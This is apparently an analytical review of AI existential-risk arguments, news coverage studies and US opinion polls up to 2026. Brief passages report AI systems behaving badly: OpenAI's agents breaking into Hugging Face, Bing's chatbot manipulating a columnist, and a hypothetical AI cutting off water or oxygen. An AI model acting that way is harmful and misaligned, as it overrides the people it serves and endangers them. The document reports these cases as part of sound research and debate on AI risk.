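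Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several ways AI could add to existential risk by changing who holds power. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could make the two countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to fight. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Companies can also become hard for governments to regulate. When Australia tried to make platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also observed that companies' decisions follow profit and are often "misaligned" with the rest of society, applying a term from AI safety research to a problem that does not depend on advanced AI.

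Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper was an early attempt to connect AI ethics with existential risk, and a sceptic can accept its argument while believing very little about future technology. Assuming so little also makes the argument vague, since almost anything that damages politics could count as a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not set out to measure the effects or weigh them against AI's benefits. They show that the routes exist, but not that they matter much. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick makes the related argument that AI working exactly as intended could irreversibly corrode democracy just by concentrating capital.

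Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that superintelligence may come. He thinks the danger lies in the power it would confer, regardless of who or what used it, and that people are worrying about the wrong thing. He builds on Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but he thinks an engineered virus might qualify, and a machine very good at science might find one quickly.

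Safeguards on a single model would not help for long. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars modifying an openly available model, which made it far more useful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies and careless developers can also build models without safeguards, and some people would use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had enough sarin to kill more than four million people.

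Nielsen calls alignment research "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to give customers the well-behaved products they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success set off the race that safety researchers had feared. He therefore believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely. He wants them to ask whether their work strengthens AI companies or builds up defences and institutions elsewhere.

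Nielsen explains well why companies fund some kinds of safety work and neglect others. It is less clear that alignment work has done net harm, since somebody would probably have found another way to make chatbots usable. He says stories about rogue AI put people off because they seem implausible. That point was stronger in 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A machine that escaped control could use a recipe for ruin just as a terrorist could, so the danger he describes adds to that of rogue AI rather than replacing it. He admits he doesn't have a complete plan for dealing with either danger.

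### Objections from both sides

AI safety researchers object that economic reform leaves the technical problem unsolved. In one of Growiec and Prettner's own examples, people need two kinds of goods, but a powerful AI has learned to value only the first. It treats any resources used on the second kind as wasted, so it stops supplying those goods, which might include fresh water or oxygen. The result is the same whether the AI belongs to shareholders, a workers' cooperative or the United Nations.

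The objection is strongest against O'Neill and colleagues, who say that post-growth policies would substantially reduce the risk but don't explain how engineers would get the right goals into a machine. It is weaker against Lovely, who mainly wants to slow the race down. A laboratory without competitors would have more time to test its systems and would be freer to abandon one that failed. Extra time would not guarantee a solution, but researchers who don't have one should want more time, and competition is much of the reason they are short of it.

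Critical scholars object that anyone who joins political economy and existential risk has already accepted a speculative premise. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council compares AI scenarios to religious prophecies of the apocalypse, in which a warning leads to a time of trials and then to a final struggle for survival. The likeness may explain the story's appeal, but accurate warnings about nuclear war can take the same form.

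Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that talk of existential risk was "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent action now. She cited President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to share safety tests only for models that were probably larger than any yet trained. Attention to future dangers had produced a rule that appeared to exempt every existing product, and she called such thresholds a "massive carveout".

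The proposals differ in how much they depend on AI threatening human survival. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen need no premise about future machines, because public ownership or a cap on data centres' energy use could be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived. Lovely makes a similar point about democratic control of AI. Growiec and Prettner's case for spending enormous sums on alignment fails if the chance of a takeover is negligible. But even on the looser scale, their realistic planner would refuse a risk of one in ten, and several of the people building these systems have put the danger at least that high.

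## What studies of news coverage show

Sinha's complaint that worries about safety had hijacked the discussion of AI has been common since the 2023 pause letter. Several groups of researchers have counted articles in ways that help to test it, and found that existential risk took up a small part of the news about AI up to October 2024.

People who argue about news coverage of existential risk often confuse the number of articles that mention it, their share of all AI coverage, and the prominence of the people quoted. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI one year and 1,000 the next, and 2 percent mention superintelligence in both years. A regular reader will come across the idea 20 times instead of twice and may well feel that it is everywhere, although its share of coverage has not changed. If half of those 20 articles quote Geoffrey Hinton, the impression will be even stronger.

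### More articles, much the same share

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared articles on AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release with those from the six months after. Their 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. They write "tenfold" in their abstract, which doesn't match these figures. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the real increase could be somewhat smaller.

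They also counted articles that mentioned AGI and found 15 before ChatGPT and 100 afterwards, about 1.9 percent of the total in each period. AGI is an imperfect stand-in for extinction, since a journalist can write about either without the other, but the result closely resembles the imaginary newspaper above. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement on AI Risk, so it includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

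*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a longer period, January 2022 to October 2024, and measured existential risk directly. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o picked out 16,312 that reported at least one harm and summarised the harms. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

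| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6 percent |
| Legal, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9 percent |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2 percent |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3 percent |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2 percent |
| Environmental | 1.9 percent |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms. The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of all the articles on AI. That figure may overstate how much coverage the threat to human survival received, because a passing mention was enough for an article to count and the category included wars and cyberattacks that might follow from a loss of control.

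Articles on discrimination and on privacy were each nearly twice as common as articles on existential risk. This counts against the claim that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of bias, though it doesn't show how much coverage bias would have received otherwise. Critics who worry about AI's use of energy and water have more grounds for complaint, since existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental harm.

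GPT-4o did not sort the harms very accurately. About 15 percent of its labels on the sample were plainly wrong. It correctly identified at least 70 percent of the sample harms in each of the six categories, and the researchers dropped six other categories on which it did worse. The true share for existential risk could therefore be a few points higher or lower, but is very unlikely to be close to half.

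However, an average over almost three years can hide a short burst of articles that mention extinction. If a tenth of the articles appeared in May and June 2023, and a third of those mentioned extinction but just over 4 percent of the rest did, the average would still be about 7 percent. Somebody who followed the news closely in those two months could then accurately remember extinction as a common topic.

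The best available weekly figures don't count coverage of extinction separately. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, studied 24,827 English-language articles on generative AI from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Software grouped the articles into 100 clusters by similarity of wording, and the researchers sorted the clusters into ten topics. The largest were companies' new technology (19 percent), regulation and security (16 percent) and business (13 percent).

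A story about extinction would probably fall under the topic of regulation and security, which also covers email fraud and the EU's AI Act. Coverage of that topic jumped in the week of 7 May 2023. Xian and colleagues link the jump to a White House meeting of technology executives three days earlier, but Hinton's departure had also just become news, and the data cannot show how much each contributed.

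### A more worried tone

Ryazanov and colleagues measured tone with frame semantics, a theory in which words call to mind typical situations with roles to fill. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and a topic, so software trained on such patterns can identify who is warning about what.

One study covered 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was neutral or helped to fight some other threat.

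Ryazanov and colleagues call the new tone cautious and even alarmist, but a large part of the increase in alarm was about particular abuses, such as more convincing email fraud and cheating in exams, rather than extinction. Another part came from vague mentions of "AI risks" or "AI dangers", which roughly doubled to about 30 percent of the sentences about danger. Some journalists may have meant extinction by these phrases, and some readers surely took them that way, so these mentions are the evidence that best supports the complaint about doom-laden news.

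Fear of losing control of AI had appeared in newspapers before, though. A 2017 study of 30 years of New York Times articles, cited by Xian and colleagues, had already found that such concerns were growing.

A sentiment-detection program rated 66 percent of their articles neutral, 28 percent positive and only 6 percent negative, which seems to contradict the results of Ryazanov and colleagues. But an article with a neutral tone can still report a warning. The sample also included more than 3,000 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, and companies seldom use press releases to warn about their own products. Articles on regulation and security were much less positive than the rest.

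### Countries and politics

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, compared six countries over the same period. It sorted the harms reported in 12,385 articles into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-4o again did the sorting and agreed with human coders much better than in the first study. The four categories below show how far national priorities differed.

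| Country | Inequality, jobs and environment | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

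The MIT catalogue has no separate category for extinction. It places it in a group called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also includes software that works badly. About a fifth of the American and Israeli articles fell into this group, the highest shares of the six, but these figures don't show how many of the articles were about extinction.

The researchers also grouped 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to get round. The study illustrates this contrast with examples rather than counts. In the 27-country study, however, 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets reported existential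 risk, against 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones.

That gap is modest, and some of the more striking figures come from small samples. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets reported existential risk, but the sample included very few such articles. Existential risk does not seem to have been a special concern of the left-leaning press, which is consistent with the range of people who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry.

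Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets could also mean different things by the same kind of harm, even when they mentioned it at similar rates. Deliberate misuse appeared in 43.1 percent of the right-leaning American articles and 36.2 percent of the left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets often meant that governments were making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets meant that extremists could use it to spread conspiracy theories. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported cases such as that of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

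### Who gets to speak

A few famous people can make a topic seem more widely discussed than it is. Ryazanov and colleagues summarise earlier research on three decades of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space and only 6 percent of the experts were women. After ChatGPT's release, references to executives, lawmakers and heads of government rose by about 70 percent relative to other frames. Ryazanov and colleagues didn't check what these people talked about, so the increase doesn't show that leaders who feared extinction became more prominent.

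A Swedish study gives the clearest account of who argued that AI might threaten humanity. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and judged 74 to be actually about AI. Three people divided up the pieces and checked whether risk was part of each one's main argument. The study classed hypothetical or existential risks as long-term, as in the claim that AI companies were playing Russian roulette with humanity. It classed concrete problems, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, as short-term risks.

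The readers classed 11 pieces as being about long-term risks, 31 as about short-term risks and 32 as not about risk. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those on short-term risks increased most. About 15 percent of the pieces were about long-term risks, twice the share in the 27-country news sample, even though this count excluded passing mentions. Bold claims about the future are presumably more useful to opinion editors than to news editors.

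Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people with jobs in industry wrote or helped to write the other three. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. The country had so few articles on existential risk that one mathematician, who wrote four, accounted for more than a third of them. The academics also included economists, philosophers and neuroscientists, but no computer scientists, who wrote almost entirely about short-term risks. Internationally, however, two of the best-known people warning of existential risk, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are computer scientists.

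One member of the Swedish team had co-written a piece in the sample arguing that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Another member coded that piece, so the co-writer's views probably had little effect on the counts.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, makes the strongest case that apocalyptic talk did dominate. He studied six companies' chatbot pages, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, including interviews with some of those figures. In his account of how the excitement grew, companies first presented programs that predict text as sources of knowledge, with invitations such as "Ask me anything". Journalists then discovered the chatbots' uncanny side, most famously when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a Times columnist to leave his wife. Newspapers went on to describe the competition between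 companies as a battle, and the open letters of 2023 turned the story into one of apocalypse or salvation. He argues that this story took attention away from questions that needed it, about who owns the models and the data.

His account of the battle is convincing because he checks who used the language. The newspaper favoured it more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that words such as "race" worried him. This is some evidence that companies did not simply dictate the story.

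His claim about attention is much weaker because he didn't count anything. He chose the 86 articles by hand from several hundred search results and looked for the rhetoric that built up the excitement. He chose the 17 figures, all men, partly because they refer to one another, so they were likely to look like a closed circle. The list includes Hinton, Bengio and Nick Bostrom but none of the well-known AI ethics researchers, so it cannot show whether the Times quoted worried scientists more often than their critics. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's master's dissertation on the British press, has a similar limitation. Horvathova examines whose voices are missing from the coverage, but uses articles chosen because they marked important moments in the debate about existential risk. These articles can show how journalists tell the story, but they can't be used to measure how often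 journalists tell it.

Bareis could still be right about the New York Times, which Ryazanov and colleagues left out because it charges for access. Paywalls also kept many articles out of both studies by Allaham and colleagues. Politicians and journalists at other outlets read such newspapers closely, so a theme could be rare on free websites and still reach policymakers.

### Social media, podcasts and interviews

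Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed a much larger body of text: 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to group words that were used in similar ways. Existential risk was one of dozens of themes they found, which ranged from vacuum cleaners to venture capital. On Twitter, the existential risk group included "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The researchers labelled one group in the news "X-risk campaigns", but its words included "autonomous weapons", so it may partly reflect the separate campaign against killer robots.

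They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The harms that interviewees raised included racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. One said he stopped paying attention completely at words like "catastrophic". Those who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks, seldom both. The main disagreement was over whether to slow development down or speed it up. The researchers recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn events, so they are not a representative sample even of the industry.

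Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can backfire, because investors who hear "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" may take away only "superintelligence is coming". They point out that Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is an anecdote, and they did not measure how often warnings backfire.

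*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) examined discussions of AI on Reddit. Three topics each made up at least a fifth of the conversation in two or more of the forums studied: whether AI is conscious or intelligent, OpenAI and its industry, and jobs. None of these is the threat to human survival, though conversations about machine consciousness may turn to machines taking over.

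*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, such as whether people could control a more intelligent system, and much less about what is valuable. This suggests that their dispute over slowing AI development, though it sounds moral in the interviews, may rest largely on different predictions. The analysis covers only guests on one podcast, and its choice of topics doesn't show how much time the podcast spent on extinction.

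### September 2026

All the counts of news articles stop by October 2024, so they leave out coverage of *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Nearly all of them also depend on English. The 27-country study includes no outlets from Latin America, and in India or South Africa an English-language newspaper reaches only part of the public. Xian and colleagues searched for language models by name, so they would have missed an article about superintelligence that didn't name one. None of these researchers tested how the articles affected readers.

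No comparable count seems to exist yet for September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published the day after Coxon's posts, described an "online panic" among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Its evidence was view counts on X, which measure a post's reach, not the amount of news coverage.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce the danger. When someone that well known changes his mind, it makes news whatever else journalists are covering. Repeating the 27-country study on articles from September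 2026 would show whether extinction dominated the news that month and how far the share had risen above 7 percent.

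## What opinion polls show

Existential risk appeared in just under 3 percent of news articles on AI up to late 2024, but a much larger share of Americans tell pollsters that it worries them. That share ranged from 16 to 73 percent in polls between August 2025 and September 2026, depending on the question. Events may also explain part of the range, since the two highest figures came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But the figures of 16 and 53 percent came only two months apart, and public opinion rarely moves that fast.

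### One fear, six questions

The lowest figure comes from the polling company YouGov (2025), which let people pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Two months later, Yahoo and YouGov asked whether AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters on how likely they thought extinction was.

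The last two polls followed Coxon's posts. The London firm Public First conducted one for Politico, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? Pick up to three | 16% picked AI |
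| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025, US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
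| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

YouGov let people pick up to three threats from a list. Nuclear war got 55 percent, climate change 34 percent, a pandemic 26 percent, an asteroid 22 percent and AI 16 percent. Someone who thought AI very dangerous but three other threats worse would not have picked it, so the 16 percent reflects how AI ranks against other threats and is a poor measure of how many people fear it.

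The Argument and Yahoo both asked about likelihood, yet Yahoo's figure is almost double The Argument's. The Argument polled seven months later, so growing alarm cannot explain its lower figure. It polled registered voters instead of all adults, which may matter a little. The wording probably matters more, because destroying humanity could mean wrecking civilisation, whereas extinction means everybody dies.

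People's concern about an event depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is, so someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance can reasonably be very concerned. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of extinction. For AI the answers nearly matched, with 44 percent thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46 percent at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, 62 percent thought it likely but only 42 percent were concerned, presumably because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it.

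In Politico's poll, 17 percent of respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. These groups total 63 percent, or 37 percent without those who answered "moderate". People may also interpret the labels differently, as one person might call a 5 percent chance moderate and another might call it very small. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The majority in its headline depends on counting people who answered "moderate" as terrified.

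Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with. It asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten the human race, while YouGov asked about AI that will cause the end of the human race. A person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still expect humanity to survive.

Another part of the difference comes from how the two polls handled undecided people. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18 percent chose it. Quinnipiac polls by telephone, and only about 2 percent of its respondents didn't choose one of the four levels of concern. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure from 45 percent to about 55 percent, which closes more than a third of the gap. The later date of Quinnipiac's poll can't explain all the rest. When YouGov repeated its question in September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives, but the 61 percent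 of liberals who were concerned was still 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole public.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever they are asked about, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes on the list. More people were also concerned about some specific causes of extinction than about extinction in general. Sixty-six percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, but only 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when 41 percent told YouGov they were concerned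 about "a technology" ending the human race, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI that spring.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys and leaves out all polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel recruited at random, the figure was 3 percent. YouGov selects and weights respondents to match the population, but its panel is opt-in, so careless clicking may inflate its figures. Careless clicking cannot explain the highest figure in the table, which comes from Quinnipiac's calls to random telephone numbers.

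The six polls suggest that most Americans believe AI could endanger humanity and that about half worry about it. Between a quarter and a half think the worst outcome is likely, but far fewer rank AI among the three greatest threats.

Many people who worry about AI are more concerned about people misusing it than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The question does not show how many people fear both. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

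### Three years of the same question

Because small changes in wording affect answers so much, the best evidence about trends comes from polls that repeat a question word for word. Our World in Data, the website that published Roser's analysis, notes that such long-run data on AI is rare. The main series on extinction is YouGov's, which began in April 2023.

Critics complained that YouGov's first poll had led people towards a worried answer. Just before the question about extinction, it had asked about a possible pause in AI research and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". About a week later, YouGov ran a second poll that put the pause question after the one about AI and extinction, asked early on about extinction from any cause, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten percent chose that answer. The share who were concerned was 46 percent in both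 polls, so the order of the questions seems to have made little difference.

The figure then changed little for three years. YouGov (2023) found 43 percent concerned that November, and the magazine New Humanist reported 39 percent in 2024. In the spring of 2026 it was back to 45 percent. By then people had read *AI 2027*, bought Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book and heard Prince Harry call for a ban on superintelligence, yet the public as a whole was no more worried about extinction than when GPT-4 was new. The share who were unsure, however, rose from 11 percent in November 2023 to 18 percent in 2026.

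Pew's series covers concern about AI in general. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for every year since 2021.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
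|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Those months also included the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement on AI Risk, so it is unclear from the timing whether people were reacting to the warnings or to ChatGPT itself. Both series suggest that most people formed their view of AI early and kept it.

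Pew asked its 2026 question in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An Ipsos poll in October, which Roser includes, found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2 percent thought it was extremely good. Ipsos asked a different question, so the result does not show whether concern had risen since the summer.

### Extinction among other worries

General concern about AI is a poor guide to fear of extinction, because the first is more common among older adults and the second among younger ones. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61 percent of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 42 percent of adults under 30. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 30 percent of those 65 and over.

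Frequent AI users show a similar reversal. In the same YouGov survey, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never did. But when the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, only 29 percent of heavy users expected it to be negative, compared with 54 percent of non-users. The surveys are three years apart, and young people use AI more, so age may explain much of this difference. Still, dislike or ignorance of AI alone does not seem to explain the fear of extinction. Frequent users may have more reason to believe AI could become very capable.

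Extinction worries people less than any of the 15 other possible harms from AI that YouGov asked about in its 2026 survey. YouGov showed each person a random ten of the 15 and asked about extinction separately. The table compares extinction with some of the other harms.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
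| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| More power for technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Reinforcement of society's biases | 37% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

These answers are evidence against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about public opinion. After three years of warnings about extinction, twice as many people were very concerned about bias, the least worrying of the 15 harms. But the survey, like the counts of news articles, cannot show how much people would have worried about bias without those warnings.

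More surprisingly, 80 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that people would have less say over decisions, which is close to the gradual loss of influence that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe. Three quarters worried about the power of technology companies. The dangers that interest political economists therefore appear to worry many more people than human extinction does. But someone who worries about less oversight might only be thinking of everyday cases, such as a bank using a computer to refuse loans.

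### Liberals and conservatives

Until 2025, worry about AI did not divide Americans by party, though Republicans were, if anything, more concerned than Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were equally concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). That October, Clearer Thinking, a website about better reasoning, published a study of 16 worries about AI in which political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. All the background characteristics the study measured together explained only 8 percent of the differences in people's concern.

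By September 2026, a gap had opened between liberals and conservatives in concern that AI could cause human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen by 19 points since 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed. Another poll that month, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a wider gap over whether AI's risks were very serious.

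| Measure | Date | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
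| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |

YouGov's total was about the same in April 2026 as in 2023, so much of the rise among liberals probably came after April 2026, unless other groups had grown less worried in the meantime. But the gap was already appearing early in 2026, when 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race.

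The simplest explanation is that people take their views from their party's leaders, since President Trump dismissed the danger and prominent Democrats took it up. If so, conservatives should have become less worried. They did not, but Trump may have kept their concern from rising, which the polls could not distinguish from his having no effect. Democrats may also have been reacting to who was in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

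The size of the partisan gap, like the overall level of concern, depends on the question. The gap is 24 points when pollsters ask whether AI's risks are very serious, but 10 points when they ask whether there is at least a moderate risk to humanity, which a majority of Trump voters say there is. According to Landymore, equal shares of Harris and Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. So the issue has become more partisan, but many voters would still agree with a Republican politician who warned about extinction.

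### Polls outside the United States

YouGov found that the share of Britons who put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, according to New Humanist. The 2023 figure is almost the same as the American one for August 2025, so the two countries look alike on this measure. Like Pew's series, the British figures show a jump around the time ChatGPT became famous.

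Much of the international polling on AI covers effects other than human extinction. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found both concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. This fits the American finding that everyday economic worries are more common than fear of extinction. The survey does not show how many people in those countries fear extinction, and answers about jobs are a poor basis for estimating it.

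### Slow down, pause or stop

Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and they prefer slowing it to stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent said so in an October AP-NORC poll. In September, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

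Politico's poll, by contrast, had respondents choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, since AI is already "good enough", and continuing it because of the benefits. Forty-eight percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted to continue. A pause probably drew more support here than stopping did in Quinnipiac's poll because people who would have liked a slower pace could not choose one. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 percent to 28, but Trump voters were nearly even, at 44 percent to 40. The parties therefore differed more over the remedy than over whether the danger was real.

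In April 2023, YouGov tested how wording affected support for a six-month pause by randomly assigning its 1,000 respondents to one of three versions of the question.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions the technology leaders who signed the pause letter and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| Mentions the letter and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but only about 330 people answered each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference of five or six points. A few days earlier, the second version had received 69 percent support in a much larger poll. Either the questions asked before it in that poll had made people more supportive of a pause, or some of the support had already fallen away.

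Support for regulation is broader than support for a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 91 percent thought it important for the country to set up guardrails. Annenberg found in the summer that 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it had done too much.

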